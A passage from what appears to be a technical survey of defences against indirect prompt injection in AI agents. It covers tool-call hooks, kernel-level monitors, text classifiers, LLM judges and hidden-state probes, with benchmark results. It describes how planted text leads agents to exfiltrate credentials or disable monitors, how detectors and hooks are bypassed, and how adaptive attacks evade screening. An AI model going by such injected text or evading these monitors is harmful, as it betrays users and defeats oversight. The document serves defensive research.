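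A simple rule about sensitive files would be hard to enforce. In the logs, agents routinely read files that contain passwords to get the connection settings stored there. Elastic suggests comparing each machine with its own past activity. If a machine normally has about four such reads a day, twenty in an hour outside the project folder would be worth investigating.

For privacy, Elastic chose not to log prompts, file contents or model responses. Its investigators can see that an agent read a key and ran an upload command, but they can't determine from the logs whether the user wanted that. A hook's position in the loop gives it an advantage in detecting injections only if the company keeps the user's request and the tool output along with the action.

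The company must also decide what happens when a hook fails. Cursor lets the action proceed unless an administrator chooses the stricter setting. Claude Code also continues execution after some hook errors. Anthropic describes the filter that decides which shell commands trigger a hook as "best-effort" and tells customers to use the permission system for firm rules.

### Pre-execution interception layers

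A pre-execution interception layer is software that checks every tool call against a company's rules before it runs. Yuan, Su and Zhao built one that works with 14 agent frameworks (*AEGIS*, 2026). It intercepts the model's reply as it reaches the agent, extracts all the text in the tool call's arguments, and compares this text with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as commands that delete database tables. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The check took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to answer.

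AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that Yuan and colleagues assembled from documented techniques. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were the same kind of legitimate database query, so an agent's false-alarm rate would depend on how often it runs such queries. The test provides little evidence about attacks made of ordinary-looking calls. An email that sends a short summary to the wrong person might not match any of the 22 patterns, and the researchers acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants.

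Companies often place such checks at several points and expect the same rule to have the same effect at each. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested this on Oathpost, a system that Shaw also built. Oathpost can check a call in four places:

- a wrapper around each tool in the agent's own code
- a gateway in front of a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools
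- a proxy on the agent's network path
- a coding agent's hook

When the gateway, proxy or hook could pass on the details of a test case, its decision matched the wrapper's in all 1,865 comparisons. In five other cases, the call contained an extremely large number and the hook's code failed before requesting a decision. Under the strict setting, Oathpost refused the call but kept no record of a decision. Under the default setting, it did not stop the call and only incremented a counter of missing evidence. The model sets a call's arguments, so an agent could have bypassed the rule without anyone tampering with the rule or the software that applies it.

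Each place also receives different information. The wrapper receives every argument but no network destination, while the network proxy receives the destination but not the tool's definition. The hook could not carry 1,188 of the 1,540 test cases. Shaw attributes 857 of those to the way the tests were set up, leaving 331 where the hook itself appears to be the limit. A company that installs a rule at only one point may therefore enforce less of that rule than it thinks.

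### Gaps in what hooks record

A hook runs only when the agent acts through the framework that contains it, so a tool that a developer writes to call a service directly bypasses the hook. Ben Naim reports that every production agent system ARMO has audited contained at least one such bypass. The problem is harder when agents can run code. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that these agents can write programs that call services directly or start other programs. The hook then records the command to run a script but not what the script does.

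Some agents have no hooks installed. Elastic used Cursor's management console to send hooks to its Linux machines, but these don't reach a developer who logs in with a personal account. Even on managed machines, the hooks stayed inactive until someone restarted Cursor. Elastic's deployment tools reported success everywhere while no data arrived. Claude Code has a similar gap in the cloud, where sessions don't read the hooks in a user's local settings file. Administrators can set organisation-wide hooks that users can't switch off from their own settings, but they first have to know that the agent exists.

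The record may also be open to tampering. eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, the project page for Zheng and colleagues' tool, warns that someone can silence or alter logs kept inside the application. Elastic says the owner of a Mac can edit its log file before the contents reach the central server. An agent running under the owner's account would normally have the same access, so a hijacked agent might be able to erase its traces. AEGIS signs each record and links it to the previous one, which exposes later changes, but it has no record of calls that bypassed it.

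### Joining system events to model traffic

These gaps are the best argument for monitoring from the operating system. Attackers can word a planted instruction in countless ways, but an agent that steals a local file has to open the file and send it somewhere. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles both operations even if the agent's framework has no record of them.

AgentSight is meant to supply the missing reasons for an agent's actions. It uses eBPF, a Linux technology for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It copies the agent's messages to the model just before they are encrypted and the model's replies just after they are decrypted, so it needs no proxy. It also records the programs, files and network connections used by the agent and any process it starts. AgentSight then links each model reply to the events that followed by checking which program started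 which, whether an event came within a fraction of a second of the reply, and whether the same file name, address or command appears in both. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether it looks like an attack.

In the staged theft, AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model classified the agent's actions, with high confidence, as inconsistent with its stated goal. This was a single case study, and Zheng and colleagues report no detection rate or false-positive rate, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9% (4.9% in the worst case). It detects attacks but does not block them, so the file may already have been stolen by the time the second model returns its result.

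#### Argus

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) presents Argus, which can also stop the action. Argus is designed to attach to an existing agent without changes to the agent's code. It finds the user's task in the traffic to the model, and accepts text as the user's only if the same text arrived through the keyboard, the command line or another approved input channel. This prevents Argus from mistaking a planted message for the user's request. A language model that receives only the user's words then lists the files and sites they name, and what the agent may do with each.

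Argus lets the agent read files and change those in its working folder. Inside the kernel, it pauses riskier operations, such as sending data over the network or deleting a file that existed before the session. It lets them proceed if they match the user's request or the company's standing list of permitted sites. Otherwise a second model, the auditor, decides whether the task requires them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and planted text tells the agent to upload a cloud password. Argus lets the agent open the password file but marks the program that opened it, and the mark spreads to any program or file that receives data from that program. The standing list of permitted sites doesn't apply to marked programs, so the upload goes to the auditor unless the user named the destination. If the auditor objects, Argus kills only the uploading program, and the agent receives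 an error and can continue the repair. After ten interventions, Argus ends the session.

Kashyap and colleagues tested this on 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks, in which an agent ran real commands. They ran each case five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of the five runs.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
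| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

(The figures without Argus seem to omit 15 attacks that try to disable the monitor first, all of which worked on every undefended model. Including them would raise the Opus figure to about 19%.)

The agents completed almost as many tasks with Argus as without it, and no attack disabled Argus. On GPT-5.1, Argus stopped 61.1% of attacks, compared with 54.8% for CaMeL, a defence that restricts tool calls according to where their data came from. The agent also completed far more tasks with Argus (98.2%) than with CaMeL (77.0%).

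Argus's results vary greatly by type of attack. On GPT-5.1, it stopped every attack in which planted documentation told the agent to run the attacker's commands, but 80% of attacks planted in search results succeeded, as did 53% of those in web pages. Kashyap and colleagues explain that these attacks use the same file reads and web requests as ordinary work, so the decision falls to the auditor. The kernel reliably records what happened, but a person or program still has to judge whether the user wanted it. With GLM-5.2, Argus raised an alert on all five harmless web-page tasks and still let 80% of the web-page attacks through.

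Argus does not try to stop attacks that use only operations the user authorised, such as writing false content into a file the user asked the agent to edit. It runs only on Linux and can't follow an attack from one independent agent to another. Browser agents, like the ones Zenity hijacked, do much of their work inside web pages, where system calls reveal little. The paper's overhead figure of about 21 milliseconds covers only the time Argus takes to attach to an agent, not the time spent waiting for the auditor.

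### What each position is good for

Hooks are the best place to judge whether an action serves the user's request, because the request, the tool output and the proposed action are all available before the action takes effect. They suit agents that work through a known set of tools, such as an assistant that handles email and calendars. For agents that run commands, hooks need to be combined with operating-system monitoring, which can track what a script does after the hook has approved it. Ben Naim recommends using both as a minimum, with a shared identifier to connect their records. ARMO sells the operating-system monitoring, but each method has gaps that justify the advice.

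A model proxy is most useful when a company can't modify an agent but can redirect its connection to the model. Network monitoring is a poor way to recognise an injection, but it can reveal unregistered agents. The network is also a natural place for egress control, which limits where data can go even if no detector notices the attack. A customer may have none of these options for an agent that runs on a provider's servers. The customer can limit which accounts it connects to the agent and ask for detailed logs, but only the provider can stop a hijacked action while it is happening.

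## Screening the text an agent reads

A hook that runs after a tool call lets a company check the tool's output before the model reads it. The usual check is a text classifier, a small model trained to tell injections from harmless text. Classifiers are cheap, and a company can add one without changing the agent or its model. But because almost everything an agent reads is harmless, even an accurate classifier can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Benchmark scores also poorly predict how many attacks a classifier will catch inside an agent.

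### How a text classifier works

The simplest screen searches for phrases that attackers often use. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the patterns in prompt-shield, Munirathinam's own open-source tool, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtle indirect injections, which lacked the usual override phrases.

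A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can catch some reworded attacks. When a tool returns output, software converts the text to tokens and runs the classifier on them to produce a score between 0 and 1. The software flags the output if the score reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tests fifteen classifiers with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, all far smaller than the models that run agents. Ten of them can read at most 512 tokens at a time, about a page of English. Software can score a longer document in pieces and keep the highest score, but if it cuts the document off instead, the classifier never reads an injection near the end.

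### What happens after a flag

The software can drop the flagged output and let the agent continue without it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. A detector that dropped flagged outputs reduced the attack success rate from 58% to 8%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 83% to 41%.

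The software can **warn** the model by passing the output on with a note that it may contain an injection. A false alarm does little harm, because the agent still has the information. But if the injection is real, the model still reads it and may follow it despite the warning.

The software can clean a tool's output by removing only the suspicious passage. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this with a second language model, which received the user's task and the tool output and returned the output without its suspected instructions. They cleaned every output, whether or not it had been flagged as suspicious. On the AgentDojo benchmark, no attack succeeded, and the agent still completed 74% of harmless tasks. But they don't consider the problem solved, arguing that such a simple defence could get a perfect score partly because the benchmark's attacks are weak.

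A model that cleans text has to read any attack in it, so the attack might hijack that model too. Soft Instruction Control, a defence described in *No More, No Less* (2026), tests for this by adding a known, harmless instruction to each output before a model rewrites it. If that instruction is still there afterwards, the rewriter has failed, and the agent halts. A second model then checks the rewritten text, and the agent also halts if this model finds an instruction.

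Fixed rules can't be hijacked in this way. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses them to remove forged conversation turns and text that addresses the agent about its task. But some of the rules match the template of AgentDojo's standard attack, so success against that attack is weak evidence of how well they would remove unfamiliar attacks.

The software can **stop the task** and ask a person what to do. This is safest if the flag is right, but a false alarm interrupts the user.

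### Judges that know the user's request

The same sentence can be an attack in one task and a proper instruction in another. An ordinary classifier can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't take the user's request into account. *AlignSentinel* (2026) therefore sorts inputs into those with no instruction, those whose instructions fit the task, and those whose instructions don't.

A language-model judge can make a similar distinction without special training. It is a general-purpose model that receives the user's request, the tool output and a question about them. Liu asked two judges whether the output was trying to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. Liu then turned the answers into scores by comparing the probabilities that the judge's first word would be "yes" or "no":

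score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A company can set a threshold on this score, as it would for a classifier. It can also change what the judge detects by rewriting the question, whereas a classifier would need new training data. However, a judge is usually larger and slower, and its input includes the attacker's text.

### Passing on only the fields a task needs

Parsing extracts only the data an agent needs, without determining whether the text contains an attack. For example, if an agent needs a colleague's email address, a tool might return the whole contact record, including a comments field where an attacker has planted instructions. The parser passes on the address and discards the rest.

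In the version by Yu and colleagues, software prompts the agent's model to describe the data a tool call should return, including its format and the values that would make sense. An age, for example, should be a number between 0 and 120. After the call, the model extracts only data that matches this description.

This doesn't help much if the user wants a summary of an entire email. Yu and colleagues handle such cases with a module called CheckTool, which shows the text to the model and checks whether it responds by calling a tool. If it does, the text may contain an injection, and the model removes the passage that triggered the call.

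They tested the combination on AgentDojo and compared it with a text classifier:

| Agent's model | Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.9% | 26.5% |
| | Classifier | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| | Parsing and CheckTool | 48.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 49.5% | 22.2% |
| | Classifier | 34.0% | 5.3% |
| | Parsing and CheckTool | 28.9% | 0.0% |
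| Qwen3 32B | None | 83.5% | 29.8% |
| | Classifier | 37.1% | 6.3% |
| | Parsing and CheckTool | 45.4% | 0.1% |

(The attack success rates are for the most effective of the three attack templates they used.)

Parsing and CheckTool together stopped nearly every attack, but the agents then failed between a fifth and almost half of the harmless tasks they could otherwise complete. With Qwen3, CheckTool often misclassified ordinary data as a trigger and deleted it. Parsing alone let through 0.8% of attacks on average across the test conditions, compared with 0.1% for the combination, but the agent completed 63.9% of harmless tasks.

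Parsing also can't verify that a value is true. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, and planted text gives the attacker's address as the doctor's. The false address has the right format, so the parser passes it on.

Lim and colleagues address this problem by checking which field a value came from. Their software treats an address in an email's sender field as more trustworthy than one in the body, where anyone can write anything. Before the agent sends something, the software checks that the user named the destination or that a tool returned it in a trusted field. The check also blocks some legitimate requests, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes, so fixed rules or a judge can allow some of the blocked calls. The protection works only if attackers cannot choose what appears in the trusted fields.

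### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents receive a million tool outputs, 100 of which contain attacks. The company's detector catches 80% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs.

- Of the 100 attacks, it flags 80.
- Of the 999,900 harmless outputs, it flags 9,999.

So only 80 of the 10,079 alarms are real, or about one in 126. Bayes' theorem gives the general result. If p is the share of outputs that contain attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

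P(attack | alarm) = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Because p is tiny, improving D helps very little. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting F to 0.1% while leaving D unchanged would raise that share from 0.8% to 7.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless output in 12,500.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would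 be real.

The journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds studies of power stations, mills and ships suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concluded that the problem persists. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business explanation.

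The rate of 100 attacks per million outputs is only an illustration. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on roughly eight web pages in a million. At that rate, the detector would raise more than 1,500 false alarms for each true one. An agent that reads email from strangers might encounter attacks far more often, especially if someone is targeting its owner.

Axelsson worried about false alarms taking up an operator's time, but an agent's software can respond to a flag automatically, which disrupts the user's task. A million outputs would make up 50,000 tasks of 20 outputs each. At the 18% interruption rate calculated earlier, the detector would interrupt about 9,100 of these tasks to catch 80 attacks. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%.

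A detector with these figures can still be useful. Its owner might accept 126 alarms for each attack caught if the agent can move large sums of money, or if a flag only triggers a slower, more careful check. But the figures show why a detector's score should include its detection rate at a very low false-positive rate.

### Testing detectors on an agent's own tool outputs

Liu's October 2026 study measured detection by fifteen classifiers and two judges at a 1% false-positive rate, using the kind of text agents receive.

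AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task. To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed those calls in an environment with no attacks. This produced 339 outputs from 97 tasks without using a language model. Liu then planted attacks in the environment, replayed the same calls, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the output of the same call in the clean run.

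Liu first tried labelling each output by searching it for the attack text. This failed because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output containing one common attack as harmless. Correct detections of that attack would then have looked like false alarms.

Liu did the same with τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu hid these attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third test set was BIPIA, an ordinary injection benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to coding questions and doesn't use an agent's tool outputs.

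The table gives some of the results. The two false-alarm columns use each classifier's default threshold, and the other three use a threshold that produces 1% false positives on that benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
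| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, 86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5 7B) | not reported | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
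| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | not reported | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard gives the password tool's harmless reply, "Password updated", an injection score of 1.00, the highest possible.

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73% of the AgentDojo attacks, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs from the same runs. Despite an AUROC of 0.83, it missed almost every attack when the threshold was set high enough to pass 99% of the harmless outputs, because many of those outputs scored as high as the attacks.

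The blocked-task figures would probably be worse in longer tasks. The AgentDojo tasks in this test produced an average of only 3.5 outputs each.

#### Which results carry over

Liu used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, to compare how the benchmarks ranked the classifiers. For rankings by detection rate, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Rankings by false-positive rate agreed more, with a τ of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. However, false-positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict those on the agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged about 1% of business emails but 67% of the harmless τ-bench outputs.

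A team choosing a classifier can estimate its false alarm rate by running it on a sample of their own agent's tool outputs. Predicting the detection rate is harder because it depends on which attacks the agent will face.

#### The role of training data

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None contained the attacks from Liu's main test, but the training and test attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. Liu therefore regards the 95.1% as a score on data similar to PIGuard's training data.

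PIGuard may simply have learned BIPIA's style of attack, but τ-bench made it possible to separate the effect of an attack's wording from that of the text around it. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu hid in product names, although only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the nine it had never seen, so training on an attack did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

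Horizon-Labs trained its detector on documents and tool responses with instructions planted in them. Liu searched five of its training datasets and found no text from any of the benchmarks' attacks, yet the detector led on both agent benchmarks. Prismor, which was trained on ordinary prompts, did well on AgentDojo, where the attacks are openly addressed to the model, and badly on τ-bench. These results suggest that a classifier works best on inputs that resemble its training data in form. The evidence is limited because only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs published enough data for an audit, and Liu's searches would have missed paraphrases.

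Formatting also had a large effect. Removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection at the default threshold. But with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3% of attacks.

#### What the judges missed

The judges caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks. The Llama judge can't have memorised AgentDojo, because its training data ends six months before the benchmark came out. However, its 55.3% detection rate is very uncertain (95% interval 27–75%), because a few high-scoring harmless outputs determine the threshold.

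On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught 61% of attacks that try to run harmful code, but only 1% of those that change how the model answers the user's question. Liu asked the judges about unrequested actions and tasks, so the wording may partly explain this gap, but Liu didn't test other wordings. Nearly every detector also missed most injections that ask for a harmless, unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector 39%, and the rest at most 20%.

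The judges were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and current models might do much better. Apart from that, the detection rates probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because Liu set each threshold using the same harmless texts as the test, which a company can't do in advance, and used only published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

### Testing detectors on real web pages

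Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested much larger models as detectors, mostly on injections from real websites. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. The team started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept each injection's wording, rewrote the page around it to protect privacy, and made a second copy of the rewritten page without the injection. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs, 32,187 of them with injections found on live websites. Because the two pages in a pair are otherwise the same, a detector can't score well by learning which topics or layouts tend to accompany attacks.

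The collection process also gives some idea of how common false alarms are in practice. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, and a search for suspicious phrases added roughly 550,000 more. Three large models then voted on whether each page contained an injection, and only 58,036 pages passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, about nine in ten of its flags would have been unconfirmed. The benchmark is also biased, since it can only include injections that the classifier or the phrase search picked up.

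Chen and colleagues gave sixteen models a page and a detection policy, but not the user's task, so these models were not judges in Liu's sense. They also trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on part of the benchmark. These are some of the results for pages in HTML, with detection rates calculated from the published accuracy, F1 and false-positive figures:

| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless pages flagged |
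|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

Large general-purpose models can recognise nearly all of these injections, but most also flag far too many harmless pages to be suitable for screening everything an agent reads. Web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. BrowseSafe-Guard has only 0.8 billion parameters and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19–181 for the frontier models.

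Liu's findings are a reason to treat that comparison with caution, because BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on pages from the same collection as the test and the general-purpose models were not. Its lead might shrink on other data. It also performed worse when the same pages were converted to Markdown, a simpler text format, flagging 7.4% of harmless pages. With a stricter threshold, it flagged 0.9% of harmless pages and caught about 84% of attacks.

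#### Models that recognise an injection and still follow it

A model can follow an injection during a task even if it identifies the same injection when asked. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen of the models each attacked page twice, once asking whether it contained an injection and once as part of a user's task. Together, the models followed the injection during the task in 11,035 cases. In 74% of those cases, the same model had flagged the page when asked about it directly.

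Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8%, GPT-5.5 on 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%.

The model that graded the runs counted an injection as "followed" if the agent moved towards the injected instruction at all, even by changing its tone or attempting a tool call that never ran. The agents also had instructions to finish the whole task without pausing for confirmation. Far fewer attacks achieved their full goal. In a separate test with a stricter measure, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only 2% of tasks.

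Still, the result is a good argument for a separate screening step. A model busy with a task may not use its ability to recognise an attack, but software can ask the question explicitly and act on the answer. (The experiment doesn't show whether a warning would have helped, because the model doing the task never received the result of the detection test.)

#### When the attacker can revise the injection

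Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that were revised after failure. They ran 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, trying the original injection first. If it failed, other models rewrote it based on the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in total. Against seven agents with no separate detector, the original injections succeeded on 0.5–4.0% of tasks. With revision, attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79–95% against the other five.

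They then put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the more vulnerable agents. The software replaced each flagged page with a notice that it had blocked the page, and the agent continued.

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Success of original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
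| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but after 64 attempts, it had prevented only about one attack in ten. Nearly all the successful attacks (848 of 862) were on pages it had classified as harmless. The other 14 succeeded even though it blocked the page, and some of these were meant to disrupt the user's task, which blocking the page can do by itself.

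The detector reduced the success rate of attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, from 82% to 67%. It was less useful against attacks that only had to alter the agent's answer, 91% of which still succeeded. Attacks that changed something were more serious, and in 182 of the 194 that succeeded, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might have had no reason to suspect anything.

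## Reading the model's internal state

The browser-agent tests showed that a model can identify an injection when asked about it and still follow the same injection during a task. Detectors that read the model's internal state look for signs of an attack while the model works, without asking it anything. They reuse numbers the model already computes, so they add almost no delay. Their published scores are often close to perfect, but a simple classifier with no access to the model can score nearly as well on the usual test.

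### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes its context in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations or hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each list. Layers also pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state of the last token before the agent's reply can reflect the user's request and everything the agent has read since.

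A linear probe converts this hidden state into a score. If h is the hidden state at one chosen layer, the score is

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers record h at many steps, label each step as an attack or not, and, without changing the model, adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for the rest.

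Software reads h after the latest tool output enters the context and before the model starts its reply, so a flag can still prevent the next action. The probe needs only a few thousand multiplications, while a language-model judge takes around a second per item.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained such probes on AgentDojo runs for eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. They labelled a step as positive if the latest tool output contained planted text, whether or not the agent obeyed it. On attacks, environments and system prompts that were absent from the training data, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.93–0.98. (The figures are slightly flattering, because the researchers chose each model's layer by its score on that same test.)

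### Two methods from 2024

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced TaskTracker, which compares the model's state before and after it reads outside text. The software records the hidden state once with only the user's request in the context and once with the outside text added, then subtracts:

Δ = h(request + outside text) − h(request)

A linear probe uses Δ to classify text as ordinary or as containing a new instruction. It was trained mostly on encyclopedia paragraphs, half of them with an ordinary instruction inserted. The test attacks included jailbreaks and malicious requests, which were not in the training data, and the AUROC still exceeded 0.99 for all six models.

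In a harder test on one model, each attack was a question addressed to the model, and the harmless text contained a similar question as a natural part of the passage. Probes on early layers barely beat guessing (0.58–0.62), but those on later layers scored at least 0.989. The later layers therefore seem to represent whether a question is an instruction to the model, a distinction that a search for question-like wording would miss.

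Later that year, *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) used a different internal signal. Each layer of a model contains several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and those before it, which determine how much information the head takes from each. The researchers found that in certain heads, an injection shifts the last token's attention from the original instruction (usually in the system prompt) to the planted one. They call this the distraction effect.

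To find these heads, they measured attention to the instruction on 30 harmless sentences, then on the same sentences with a crude attack appended. They kept a head only if

μ_normal − 4σ_normal > μ_attack + 4σ_attack

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that attention. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads passed. The average attention that the chosen heads give to the instruction is the "focus score", and a low score triggers a flag. On two collections of short prompts, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00, and Hung and colleagues concluded that the same heads work across datasets.

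That conclusion did not hold for agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reproduced the average of 0.97 on one of those collections but got only 0.57 on AgentDojo, where tool outputs are much longer. The focus scores of harmless and attacked outputs largely overlapped there. In one small model, about 42% of heads attended more to the user's request under attack, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all such heads. A classifier that weighted every head reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo, but at most 0.65 after training on other data. The AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a fall from 0.97 to 0.57 is unlikely to be due to chance.

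Attention methods also use more memory than their published descriptions suggest. Kawasaki and Lee measured a peak of 9.6 GB with the usual implementation for an input of 2,048 tokens, compared with 1.7 GB for the model alone and 2.2 GB for a classifier on hidden states.

### What probes learn from the usual test

A probe can use any difference between its positive and negative examples. In the usual test, both kinds of example come from the same attacked runs. The step just after the agent reads planted text is positive, and every other step is negative. Positive steps therefore tend to occur at particular points in a run and to follow longer tool outputs.

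Kale and Vishwanath measured how much these differences matter in six open models with between 8 and 31 billion parameters (*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, October 2026). They first trained a classifier on seven numbers: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, whether the latest message was a tool output, and the lengths of the whole prompt, the latest tool output and all tool outputs together.

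This classifier used no data from the model and none of the words in the text, yet its AUROC was 0.91–0.98. Standard probes, which follow Dong and colleagues' method, scored 0.97–1.00. Without the lengths, the classifier scored 0.80–0.86 using only the four numbers that describe position in the conversation. Testing on unseen attacks and environments can't expose this shortcut, because AgentDojo puts injections at predictable points in all of them.

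#### Twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath then built test cases in which position and formatting give nothing away. Suppose the agent has just opened a bill that contains an attack, in the form of a formatted message that claims to come from the user. They compared that step with four others:

- **Clean twin:** the same step of the same task, with no injection in the bill.
- **Look-alike:** the same formatted message with a harmless notice inside, such as a change to a meeting time.
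- **Harmless instruction:** a sentence meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- **Plain-text attack:** the attacker's request without the formatting.

A good probe would flag only the original attack and the plain-text attack, but standard probes flagged nearly everything. Kale and Vishwanath trained new probes, adding clean runs (which include the twins) and look-alikes as negative examples and plain-text attacks as positive ones. They call the added negatives "matched" because each shares an attack's position, and the look-alikes also share its formatting.

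They also switched the training method to regularised logistic regression. To separate the effects of the two changes, they ran the new method on the standard data as well. The table gives medians over the six models.

| Applications tested | Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
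| Seen in training | Standard | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 79% |
| | New method, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% | 91% |
| | New method, matched data | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% | 95% |
| New | Standard | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% | 80% |
| | New method, standard data | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% | 69% |
| | New method, matched data | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% | 82% |

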